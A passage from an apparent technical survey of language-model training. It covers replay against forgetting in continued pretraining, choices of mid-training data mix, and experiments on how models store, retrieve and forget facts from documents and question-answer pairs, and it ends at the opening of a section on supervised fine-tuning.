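A milder change needs less replay. When the new text was SlimPajama, another English collection with many of the same kinds of source as the Pile, the loss on the Pile rose by 0.27 without replay and by 0.06 with 5% replay. For a model with 10 billion weights, the rises were 0.23 and 0.04. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) covers models from 99 million to 6 billion weights and fits a power law in which the loss on earlier tasks falls as models grow. Scale and replay both help, but in the SlimPajama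 runs of Ibrahim and colleagues, 5% replay reduced forgetting far more than using a model about 24 times as large.

A model forgets some kinds of knowledge faster than others, so using a single share of replay data for the whole run is imprecise. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on legal text and on German and tracked the loss separately for different categories of general knowledge. With a fixed share, the categories that the models forgot most without replay were still the ones they forgot most with it, and some of the replay went to categories that hardly needed any.

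An alternative method chooses the text during training. For each batch, it scores twice as many candidate passages as it needs. The score for a passage from the new domain is the model's current loss on it minus the loss of a specialist model already fully trained on that domain, which estimates how much the model still has to learn. The score for an old passage is the current loss minus the original model's loss, which measures how much the model has forgotten. The highest-scoring passages from both groups go into the batch. At the start the model has forgotten nothing, so new text dominates, and the share of replayed old text grows as the model forgets.

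When a model with 12 billion weights was trained on legal text, this reduced the rise in general loss to 0.071, from 0.125 with a fixed share of 10%, at the same loss on legal text. Scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 4.9 points instead of 6.7. The pretraining data for Qwen3.5-9B is not public, so Thede and colleagues replayed another company's data. General loss still improved, but the advantage on benchmarks was smaller. Loss on substitute data is evidently an imperfect guide to the abilities a model is losing.

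The method also uses more compute at the same token count, because it needs the specialist model first and an extra scoring pass at every step. Someone adapting a model once might do as well by trying three or four fixed shares.

Marek and colleagues avoid the need for old data altogether. They sample text from the model before the new training starts and use it as the replay data. Their loss has a second term,

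L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

where λ sets how strongly training protects the old predictions. In the version that worked best, L_replay is the KL divergence between the original model's probabilities and the current ones. It asks only that the predictions stay the same, and doesn't reward the model for learning anything further from the replayed text. They tried it on a model with 205 million weights that went from educational web pages to 10 million tokens of mathematics. The model's own samples limited forgetting about as well as real pretraining text did.

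Replay stops working well when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues compared two models of 6 million weights, one pretrained on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. With the KL term, the first learned Spanish with almost no loss of English, while the second lost some English with every improvement in Spanish. These are toy models, but heavy pretraining of small models is now normal practice. The smaller Olmo 3 model had about 850 tokens per weight, and nobody has yet shown where between 20 and 17,000 this trade-off begins for a model of its size.

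### Results in specialised domains

Continued pretraining can substantially improve larger models' benchmark scores. Faroz describes FinPythia, a model with 6.9 billion weights that its developers trained on a further 23.9 billion tokens of financial text, about 8% of the amount used in its original pretraining. Its accuracy on financial tasks rose by an average of 8.3 percentage points, and it kept its scores on general tests. He also cites a model with 15 billion weights that had already trained on 8 trillion tokens. Training on a further trillion raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, from 59.3 to 65.3. Accuracy rose more between 100 and 300 billion tokens of this further training than between 300 billion and a trillion.

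Faroz trained a model with 125 million weights on a billion tokens of educational web pages and reports a relative improvement of 8.1% on MMLU. The score rose from 23.0% to 24.9%, which is still no better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Loss fell steadily during training, so the model was learning to predict the new text better, but MMLU couldn't detect that improvement in a model this small.

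### Preparing a model for fine-tuning

A better fit to specialised text is more useful if it survives supervised fine-tuning, which most models go through next. Liu and colleagues ran the most controlled study of whether it does. They pretrained models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1 billion weights, on 128 billion tokens. The control runs used only web pages from the C4 collection. In each of the other runs, they replaced part of C4 with one of five specialised sources partway through training. Code made up 20% of the text after 12.6 billion tokens, and mathematics made up 12% after about 42 billion. Instructions (5%), general-knowledge questions (20%) and higher-quality web pages (20%) were each added after about 84 billion.

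They then fine-tuned every model separately on four small datasets: 5,000 Python samples, 7,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 1,000 chat examples from LIMA and about 13,700 science questions from SciQ. The table gives the loss on held-out examples for the models with 1 billion weights, averaged over five runs.

| Mix before fine-tuning | Python | GSM8K | LIMA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
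| C4 only | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.858 |
| Code | 1.888 | 0.927 | 3.315 | 1.873 |
| Mathematics | 2.175 | 0.851 | 3.310 | 1.876 |
| Instructions | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.856 |
| Knowledge questions | 2.174 | 0.943 | 3.315 | 1.856 |
| Better web pages | 2.175 | 0.943 | 3.314 | 1.857 |

Continued pretraining on code lowered the loss on Python by 0.286, which reduced perplexity from 8.8 to 6.6. Training on mathematics lowered the loss on GSM8K by 0.091. Almost all the other losses in the table barely changed, and no mix moved the loss on LIMA by more than 0.006.

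Mid-training on the knowledge questions affected chat in the smaller models. It lowered the loss on LIMA from 3.828 to 3.736 in the model with 160 million weights and raised it slightly in the one with 410 million. The instruction mix was a weak test of whether mid-training affects chat, because instructions made up only 5% of the last 44 billion tokens, or about 2 billion, and the learning rate was already low by then.

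Liu and colleagues also measured the loss on C4 after fine-tuning, to see how much general ability the models had kept. The right mix usually helped here too. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the 1-billion-weight model with mathematics in its mix had a C4 loss of 3.018, against 3.134 for the control. For Python, the benefit of the code mix was large at 410 million weights (4.608 against 5.032) and almost nothing at 1 billion (3.070 against 3.075). This may be because the learning rates that worked best on Python were four to eleven times as high for the smaller models as for the largest one, which left much more forgetting for the code mix to prevent in the smaller models.

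#### Measuring the distance between texts

To predict which mix would help which task, Liu and colleagues compared the datasets by their tokens. For each dataset they counted how often every token occurs, ignoring order, and combined three standard measures of similarity:

similarity = 0.4 × cosine + 0.3 × Jaccard + 0.3 × Jensen–Shannon

The cosine term compares the directions of the two frequency lists, treated as vectors. The Jaccard term is the share of distinct tokens in either dataset that appear in both, and the last term compares the two sets of frequencies as probability distributions. Similarity was computed on the whole mix, so for a mix with 20% code, the 80% of web text counted too. A mix's "proximity advantage" for a task is its similarity to the task's data minus plain C4's similarity to the same data.

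In the smallest models, this number had a correlation of 0.87 with the improvement after fine-tuning. The correlation was weaker in larger models, and a few code and mathematics pairs at one end of the scale probably account for much of it. Brackets, indents and words like "return" are common in Python and rare on web pages, so even a crude count can show that a code mix is closer to the task. However, a correct program gets the same count as its tokens in random order. Liu and colleagues first tried comparing the texts with embedding models, which represent a passage's meaning as a list of numbers, but the results for code were implausible. The count takes little compute, so it is a practical way to screen datasets.

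#### A bound on forgetting

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit for general ability with an inequality. Let J_P be the loss on the pretraining text and J_T the loss on the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning starts from weights θ₀ and takes K steps with learning rate η. The rise in J_P over those steps, which is the forgetting, satisfies

J_P(θ_K) − J_P(θ₀) ≤ −η Σ ⟨∇J_P(θ_k), ∇J_T(θ_k)⟩ + η L_P (J_T(θ₀) − J_T*)

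The sum covers every step of fine-tuning. The product in angle brackets is positive when a step that helps with the new task also helps with the old text, and negative when it hurts the old text, which raises the limit. The last term depends on how far the model's starting loss on the task is above J_T*, the lowest possible loss. L_P describes how sharply the gradient of J_P can change as the model's weights change.

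A model that has already trained on code starts fine-tuning on Python with a lower J_T(θ₀). This makes the last term smaller, so the limit on forgetting is also smaller if the first term stays the same.

A smaller upper limit on forgetting doesn't prove that a model forgets less. If the limit is 0.5 for one model and 0.3 for another, the first could still forget 0.1 and the second 0.2. Mid-training also changes the path that fine-tuning takes, so the first term of the inequality may not stay the same. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent and a smooth loss, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that these assumptions hold generally for large models. It also measures forgetting only from θ₀, which leaves out whatever the model lost during mid-training. The evidence for less forgetting comes from the measured losses on C4, and the inequality suggests a reason for them.

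Some evidence from inside the models fits the same explanation. Liu and colleagues gave programming problems to models before and after fine-tuning and compared their activations, the numbers each layer produces, using a measure called centred kernel alignment. It equals 1 when two layers arrange the same inputs in the same pattern, even if the individual numbers differ. Fine-tuning changed the final layer less in models that had trained on the code mix than in models that hadn't. After fine-tuning, the two groups had very similar activations, so the models trained on the code mix had started closer to where both ended up. The effect was weaker when the inputs were ordinary web pages.

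#### When to start, and how much to mix in

In their two smallest model sizes, Liu and colleagues also varied when the code mix started, from 12 to 105 billion tokens, and how much of the text was code, from 10% to 80%. The best result on Python came from an early start with 80% code. When the mix started at 105 billion tokens, 80% code did much worse than 10%.

Using a larger share of code didn't make up for introducing it later either. Results got worse as the starting point moved from 42 billion tokens, with 10% code, to 63 billion with 20% and 84 billion with 30%. Training always ended at 128 billion tokens, so those runs contained about 9, 13 and 13 billion tokens of code, and a shortage of code cannot explain the decline. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less adaptable as pretraining goes on.

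The learning rate is a simpler explanation for part of this. All the runs shared one cosine schedule, which had lowered the rate to about a third of its peak by 84 billion tokens and about a tenth by 105 billion, so code introduced late moved the weights less. A run that re-warmed the rate, as Ibrahim and colleagues recommend, might recover some of the loss. The learning rate does not explain why more code was worse than less at the same late starting point, because both runs had the same schedule. The abrupt change may have caused a temporary drop from which the model had not recovered when training ended, but the experiment did not test that.

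The timing also matters for the study's best-known conclusion, that mixing specialised and general text is better than using specialised text alone. For models with 160 million weights, the loss on Python after fine-tuning was 2.314 with C4 only, 2.219 after a switch to pure code and 2.134 with the 20% mix. The mix also gave a lower loss on C4, 5.079 compared with 5.369.

But the two runs differed in timing as well as in their share of general text. Training on the mix began at 12.6 billion tokens, and training on pure code began at 83 billion. The model trained on pure code therefore processed about 45 billion tokens of code, twice the 23 billion in the mix, and processed all of them in the last third of training at a falling learning rate. Its worse result might come from the missing general text or from the late start. The comparison for mathematics has the same flaw, because training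 on pure mathematics began at 105 billion tokens.

The experiments on timing give a fairer comparison because they test different shares of specialised text from the same starting point. They support keeping a lot of general text when the specialised text is added late, as it usually is when adapting a finished model. For a developer who can add it early, they support using less general text, at least for performance on Python. The 20% code mix ran for nine-tenths of the training, so it is closer to a change in the pretraining data than to the short middle stage that most developers call mid-training.

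### Trade-offs between domains in Olmo 3

In models of a more practical size, the specialised sources also compete with each other. Ettinger and colleagues ran two trial versions of Olmo 3's mid-training stage, each with 100 billion tokens. The first replaced all the mathematics, code and worked reasoning with more web pages, question-answer data and instructions. The second replaced the question-answer data and instructions with more mathematics, code and reasoning, but kept some web text so that the mix would not move too far from the pretraining data. The table compares the benchmark scores of both versions with those of the balanced mix the team chose.

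| Type of task | Question-answer mix | Mathematics and code mix | Balanced mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.5 | 60.8 | 57.3 |
| Code | 11.9 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 66.3 | 62.5 | 66.4 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 78.1 | 69.6 | 77.4 |
| Questions with written answers | 72.5 | 65.9 | 73.1 |

Compared with the balanced mix, leaving out the question-answer data raised the mathematics score by 3.5 points but lowered the score on questions with written answers by about 7 points. Leaving out mathematics and code lowered the mathematics score by 30 points and barely improved any other score. The balanced mix did well because the benefit of each source levels off. Beyond a certain amount, more question-answer data no longer improved the scores, so the team could use more of other sources instead.

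Adding a single dataset can also raise one benchmark score while lowering another. The team tested each candidate dataset by training on 5 billion tokens of it and 5 billion of web text, then comparing the scores with those from training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. A set of quiz questions made from Reddit discussions raised MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8 and lowered GSM8K from 22.4 to 21.2. A set of worked reasoning raised GSM8K from 18.4 to 26.8 and lowered MMLU from 55.2 to 53.7. Differences of about a point may be noise, but the larger ones follow the same pattern as the full-size trials.

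In the final 7-billion-weight model, mid-training raised the average mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8 and the code score from 19.8 to 31.9, using less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining. The next stage, which taught the model to handle longer documents, reversed some of these gains. In a preliminary trial of 10 billion tokens, scores on ordinary tasks fell by 2.5 points when long documents made up two-thirds of the data, and by 0.8 points when they made up one-third. The team chose the smaller share and filled the rest with text from the mid-training mix, but the mathematics score still fell from 59.8 to 54.4, and from 69.7 to 61.4 in the 32-billion-weight model.

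## How new facts are learned from documents and from question-answer pairs

The common claim that continued pretraining supplies knowledge combines three claims: training stores a fact in the weights, the model can retrieve it when asked, and the model retains facts it learned earlier. After training on "Strep throat is treated with penicillin", a model might complete that sentence correctly but fail to answer "What treats strep throat?". It might also learn to answer the question but forget the treatment for another infection in the process.

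### Stored facts that a model fails to retrieve

The gap between storing and retrieving facts is large even in strong models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. To check storage, they gave each model the article up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply the missing piece. To check retrieval, they asked four questions without the article, two for each direction of the fact. For the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, two questions ask for the club and two ask for the band.

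By these tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not retrieve 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not retrieve directly. Part of the gap follows from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. The definitions don't explain why models did worse on questions that reversed the order of the article, even though they were just as good at picking the right answers to those questions from a list.

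### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

Researchers need full control of the training data to find out why a model stores a fact in a form it cannot use. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person from templates. They trained a randomly initialized model with 124 million weights on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half.

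With one biography per person, the model predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy given the preceding text of the biography, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. Varying the text solved the problem, while a larger model, more passes over the biographies and other fine-tuning settings did not.

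| Biographies per person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| Five, same wording, sentences shuffled | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

When the sentences always come in the same order, a model can predict the employer from the facts before it. For example, it can learn that somebody born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton who studied communications at MIT works at Meta. This rule predicts the text perfectly, but it doesn't help answer a question that gives only the name. To test for this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict the employer from the model's activations at different points in the biography. For the model trained on one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer. For the model trained on five reworded and shuffled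 versions of each biography, it was right almost every time from the first position they tested, before any of the six facts had appeared. Shuffling made the earlier facts unreliable for predicting later ones, so training linked each fact to the name.

Two further results help explain why ordinary models do better than 9.7%. Giving only some of the people several varied biographies also raised accuracy on people who had just one. The many web pages about celebrities may similarly help a model with obscure people. When training mixed single biographies of everyone with questions and answers about half of the people from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. In that run, question-answer entries outnumbered biographies four to one. The model first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies.

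### How facts form during training

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed this process step by step in a model with 44 million non-embedding weights. They used similar invented people but gave every biography new wording. They measured the loss only on the tokens that state a fact, in sentences whose wording the model had not seen for that person. A model that has learned how common each birthplace is, but not who was born where, can at best reach a loss equal to the entropy of the birthplace distribution. A loss below that shows that the model has learned facts about individuals.

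The model reached that level quickly, then stayed there for a long time before the loss fell again. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the attention layers, which carry information from one position in a text to another, were learning to bring the person's name to the position where the model had to predict the fact. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by imposing the attention patterns of a model that had passed the plateau on a new model throughout its training, and the new model had no plateau. Training on a small group of people first and on everyone afterwards also shortened the plateau, and the model knew more facts by the end.

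In the same experiments, as soon as the model began to learn facts about the people in its data, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people who were not in it. When it was then trained on new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the original people within a few hundred steps, and by then it had learned very little about the new ones. With earlier data replayed, the model forgot less by the end, but the initial drop still occurred. Zucchet and colleagues call this further training fine-tuning, but the new material consisted of biographies, so it was closer to continued pretraining.

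The attention patterns hardly changed as the model lost the old facts. A toy network with no attention layers showed the same behaviour, so the damage probably occurs in the feed-forward layers, which process each position of the text separately and hold much of what a model can recall about a name.

### New articles for Llama 2

Continued pretraining starts from a model that has already trained on a great deal of varied text, including questions with answers. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, measured how much such a model learns from new documents. They trained Llama 2 on the opening sections of 256 Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, which its pretraining data was unlikely to contain. The version with 7 billion weights made ten passes, until its perplexity on the articles reached about 1, meaning it predicted nearly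 every token correctly. They then asked it roughly five questions about each article.

They also had 1,720 other film articles with their own questions, and they varied when the model trained on those. The model never trained on questions about the 256 test articles. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the reference answer exactly.

| Training | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
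|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| Test articles only | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All articles, then questions | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| All articles and questions mixed | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Questions with their articles, then test articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| No training, but the article in view | 72.2 | 78.2 |

Training on documents alone roughly tripled the smaller model's score, so continued pretraining added knowledge that the model could use. But a model that could recite the articles almost perfectly still answered fewer than a third of the questions. Instruction tuning after training on the documents, which is the usual order, added less than three points for the smaller model. Training on the questions first added much more. The best version, which Jiang and colleagues tried only on the smaller model, scored 48.1%. It trained the model on the questions alone, then on the questions with their articles,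 and finally on the test articles.

One explanation is that documents state facts in a form that is hard to extract. For example, the article on *Oppenheimer* contains the words "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" but doesn't name the film in that sentence. A question such as "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?", paired with its answer, connects the film, the role and the name directly. A model trained on such questions may make the same connection when it later trains on an article about another film.

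Several checks support this. Adding the test articles to the instruction-tuning stage left the score at 30.2%, so forgetting the articles while training on the questions does not explain why the usual order does badly. Doubling the loss weight of the answer words in each article did not help either. The model scored 38.2% when each question came immediately before its article in training, and 27.2% when the question came immediately after.

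The advantage of the early-question method depends on repetition. With a single pass over the questions and their articles, the method scored 33.3%, only three points above the usual order. Most of the gain appeared with three passes. The advantage also depends on the subject. When the early questions came from other subjects, the smaller model scored 36.9% on films, still above the 23.6% for the usual order with the same data.

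### Rewriting a small corpus

Web text repeats well-known facts in many forms, but a company's manuals or a small medical archive may state each fact only once. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that plain continued pretraining on a small corpus is ineffective. Several groups therefore train on many rewrites of the source text, produced by a language model.

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) describes an early version of this approach. It expanded 1.3 million tokens of stories and articles to 455 million by having GPT-4 describe how the people, places and things in each text relate to one another. After training on this material, Llama 3 8B correctly answered more questions about the originals without access to them. Each doubling of the number of synthetic tokens raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*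 (2025), Lin, Berges and colleagues had the model devise its own ways of studying a text before rewriting it. Their model with 8 billion weights correctly answered 66% of a set of Wikipedia-based questions, about four times as many as a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the source documents.

A simpler method works at least as well. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses seven fixed prompts to generate key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers and a teacher's explanation. Applying the prompts repeatedly to 200 short Wikipedia passages produced about 120 million tokens, some 4,000 times the length of the originals. Qwen2.5-7B generated this text and was then trained on it. Its accuracy on 974 questions about the passages rose from 31.3% to 91.3%, compared with 91.4% for the original model when given the passages.

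Most of the difference in scores came from the amount of rewriting. Five generated texts per passage, as in an earlier method called SEAL, gave 58.2%, and 27 gave 70.7%. Tang and colleagues needed about 3,200 per passage to reach 91.3%.

The variety of the synthetic texts also mattered. SEAL uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the texts, rewarding it when they improve another model's answers. It did better than the seven prompts when there were few texts, but reached only 74.2% at 120 million tokens. By then its texts were so repetitive that a compression program could shrink them more than four times as much as the texts from the seven prompts. Using just one of the seven prompts, with 22 million tokens in each case, lowered accuracy by 2 to 9 points.

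These results address the problem that Allen-Zhu and Li identified, but they required far more text than the original passages contained. The passages came to roughly 30,000 tokens, while the rewritten version used for training was as large as the dataset for a substantial fine-tuning run.

### New facts in supervised fine-tuning

People or other models write the replies in a fine-tuning set, so the replies often contain facts the model has not stored. Researchers had long suspected that training on such replies teaches a model to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of this suspicion.

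The researchers first sorted simple factual questions by how well PaLM 2-S, a Google model, could already answer them. They asked each question many times with different examples in the prompt. They counted a question as unknown if the model never produced the right answer, and sorted the rest into three grades, from firmly to weakly known. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions, and tested each fine-tuned model on questions that weren't in any of the sets.

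The model learned the answers to unknown questions much more slowly than those to known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the data made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 passes the model had learned every example, and in the run where half of them were unknown, test accuracy had dropped from 43.0% to 38.8%.

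Gekhman and colleagues summarised all their runs with a linear formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known examples the model has learned so far, and U is the same share for unknown examples. Learning an unknown example lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it. In the run that used only unknown examples, accuracy on firmly known facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

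Fine-tuning on known facts improved retrieval most when the model could already answer the training questions only some of the time. Training on these questions gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for questions it always got right. The gain came from better recall of other facts that the model had also recalled only some of the time, so this fine-tuning made stored facts easier to retrieve rather than teaching them to the model.

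Stopping early and filtering out unknown examples both avoid most of the harm. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered did not fall with further training. It answered about 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% without this change, but gave far fewer wrong answers.

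### What the new facts damage

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment on open models to find the cause. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 8,000 that it never answered correctly. They held out another set of firmly known questions to measure whether the model retained old facts.

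Accuracy on the held-out questions peaked at 93% within the first two passes, while the model was learning the answer format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts, and stopped falling once the model had learned nearly all of them. A model fine-tuned only on the known questions showed no such fall and finished at 96%. In two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, the fall was 11 to 12 points. Accuracy fell further on facts that the small model had been able to retrieve only some of the time, from about 64% to 43%.

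Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations. Fine-tuning may teach the model to answer whether or not it has learned the fact. The model may run out of capacity to store facts. Or new facts may interfere with old ones that the model represents similarly.

To separate these, they taught the model invented places, each in a real country. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases, but accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million name-like places and by no more than 4 with a million random identifiers.

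This is strong evidence that the model isn't running out of room, since both sets contained the same number of facts. A later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), estimates that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, or about 3 billion bits for a model of this size. Choosing one country out of about 200 takes less than 8 bits, so the answers for a million places need at most 8 million bits. Pretraining may have used up much of the capacity, but in that case the random identifiers should have caused damage too.

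The damage also grew gradually with similarity. Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each realistic place name with random characters and measured how closely the original model's representations of the new names resembled those of real cities. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
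| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory accounts for this pattern. Suppose that the network stores each fact by pairing a vector k for the place with a vector u for the country. A training step on a new place with learning rate η then changes the score of a country y for an old place by

change = η × ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

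Here u_new is the vector of the new place's country, and ū is the average country vector under the model's current prediction. The first product in angle brackets determines how strongly the step favours country y, and the second is the overlap between the two places' vectors. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes its prediction for Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar vectors. The vector for "Loc_fcfb46ee" is less similar to Milan's, so teaching the model where that place is changes the prediction for Milan less. Kaplan and colleagues offer this as a qualitative account that predicts which facts suffer most, but not how much they suffer.

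The experiment is weaker evidence against the first explanation, the habit of answering without the fact. A habit of guessing learned on plausible place names could easily spread to real ones such as Milan, but there is no reason to expect this of a habit learned on strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The graded results also fit this explanation. Gekhman and colleagues also found that learning unknown facts lowered accuracy on kinds of questions absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, learning where places are could harm answers about who founded a company. They took this as a sign of learned behaviour. Interference between similar names doesn't easily explain it, though both causes may contribute to the overall loss of accuracy.

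It is also unclear whether the old facts are gone from the weights. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some errors may occur because the model has become worse at retrieving facts it still stores. One of their side results shows that fine-tuning can damage retrieval even when the training data contains no new facts. Training only on questions whose answers the model firmly knew cut its accuracy on weakly known ones from about 15% to under 5%.

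### Learning new facts with less forgetting

The remedy that Kaplan and colleagues propose is self-distillation. They fine-tune the model for one pass on known questions, so that it learns the answer format, and save a copy. They then continue on all 16,000 questions with a second term in the loss:

L = L_task + λ × KL(saved copy ‖ current model)

L_task is the usual loss on the replies. The second term is the same kind of penalty that Marek and colleagues applied to text sampled from the original model, but here it applies to the fine-tuning examples, so the method needs no extra text.

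With λ set to 1, held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% in ordinary fine-tuning. Applying the penalty only to the 76 most probable tokens at each position worked almost as well, while applying it to 76 random tokens did nothing. The benefit therefore comes from preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers. Methods that restrict changes to the weights rather than the predictions helped much less. The best one, which trains a small set of added weights, ended at 83.4% on the held-out questions, compared with 90.8% for self-distillation.

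If a developer doesn't want the model to learn new facts, freezing part of it is simpler. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the main experiment while updating only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers. The table gives accuracy as a fraction.

| Weights updated | Known questions | New facts | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.946 | 0.010 | 0.931 |
| Feed-forward only | 0.997 | 0.941 | 0.782 |
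| All | 0.990 | 0.946 | 0.780 |
| All, known questions only | 0.999 | not in training | 0.958 |

Updating only the attention layers taught the model to answer in the right format and preserved the old facts, but taught it almost none of the new ones. Updating only the feed-forward layers taught it both the format and the new facts, but caused as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning.

Formats and facts do not divide neatly between the two kinds of layer. The model learned 9% of the new facts when the team updated only one part of the feed-forward layers, and 24% when they updated only the remaining part. Held-out accuracy was 0.918 and 0.883, respectively. Forgetting rose with the number of new facts learned, whichever weights were updated. The paper also contradicts itself on the attention layers. An appendix states, without figures, that updating just a single part of the attention block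 prevented forgetting and updating the whole block did not, but the measured accuracies for the two are almost the same.

Ordinary instruction data causes a milder version of the problem. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that contains facts only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts rose from 82% to a peak of 87%, then fell to 79.5%. It ended at 85% with self-distillation and at 86% when they updated only the attention layers. The test had 229 questions, so after ordinary fine-tuning the model answered only about six fewer correctly than before. The larger fall from the peak is more convincing, and it suggests that early fine-tuning improves retrieval before new facts begin to do harm.

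### Documents and question-answer pairs compared

Fine-tuning can evidently teach facts, since the models in these experiments learned almost 95% of 8,000 new ones. But they were tested on the same questions they were trained on, so the result shows that they stored the answers, not that they could use them when a question was reversed or reworded. Models trained on single biographies failed that test.

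In larger experiments, models trained on question-answer pairs do well on new questions. In the study by Tang and colleagues, training on 120 million tokens of these pairs gave 89.6% on the Wikipedia passages. The same amount of rephrased text gave 86.9%, and the seven prompts, one of which also produces questions with answers, gave 91.3%. On a harder set of long stories and articles, with 455 million tokens, question-answer pairs reached 52.3% and the seven prompts 57.0%.

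In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the formats on the same long texts with Llama 3.1 8B. When this model wrote its own training data, it learned more per token from question-answer pairs than from any of three kinds of synthetic document. The answers had to include a short explanation, and accuracy was poor without one. When a model with 70 billion weights wrote the data instead, Llama 3.1 8B learned more from the documents but about the same amount from the question-answer pairs, which closed the gap.

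Scores levelled off at about 62% with either format alone. The original model scored about 65% when given relevant passages to consult, and training on equal parts of both formats raised the score to 67%. Han and colleagues suggest that the pairs mainly teach a model how to recall facts and the documents mainly supply the facts. As evidence, they found that a model trained on documents about the stories did better on the stories when question-answer pairs about medical records were added. That comparison counts only the tokens about the stories, so the mixed run trained on about twice as much text in total. Adding pairs about the stories worked better still, so those pairs must have supplied facts too.

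In these comparisons, changing the format at a fixed number of tokens usually changed accuracy by a few points, while going from five rewritten versions of a passage to thousands changed it by more than thirty points. The studies that make fine-tuning look like a poor way to add knowledge gave the model each new fact in one question and repeated that question for up to 50 passes, whereas those that make continued pretraining look good used hundreds or thousands of varied texts about each source, and some added replay. Much of the difference that people attribute to the stages may therefore come from the amount and variety of the data.

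Training on documents can also make a model forget old facts. Zucchet and colleagues saw this with biographies, and Jiang and colleagues found that Llama 2 got worse at answering older factual questions as it learned new film articles more thoroughly. None of these experiments compares how much a model forgets when it learns the same facts from documents and from question-answer pairs, with equal variety and repetition.

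## What supervised fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, but developers mostly use it to change how the model responds to people. A base model can already write good answers to many questions, but not reliably. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) write in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that base models tend to repeat a question, add further questions, supply background about it, or answer it in a form that people find unhelpful.

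### The behaviours it adds

Some of the clearest examples come from LIMA, a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned on 1,000 example replies. They used no reinforcement learning, so the model's behaviour shows what example replies can do on their own.

A fine-tuned model treats the text it receives as a request, even when the request is unfamiliar. For example, a user asked LIMA to order a large pizza from Domino's, though its training data contained nothing similar. LIMA explained how to order one, with a placeholder instead of a link, and added that it could not place the order itself because it had no card details or address.

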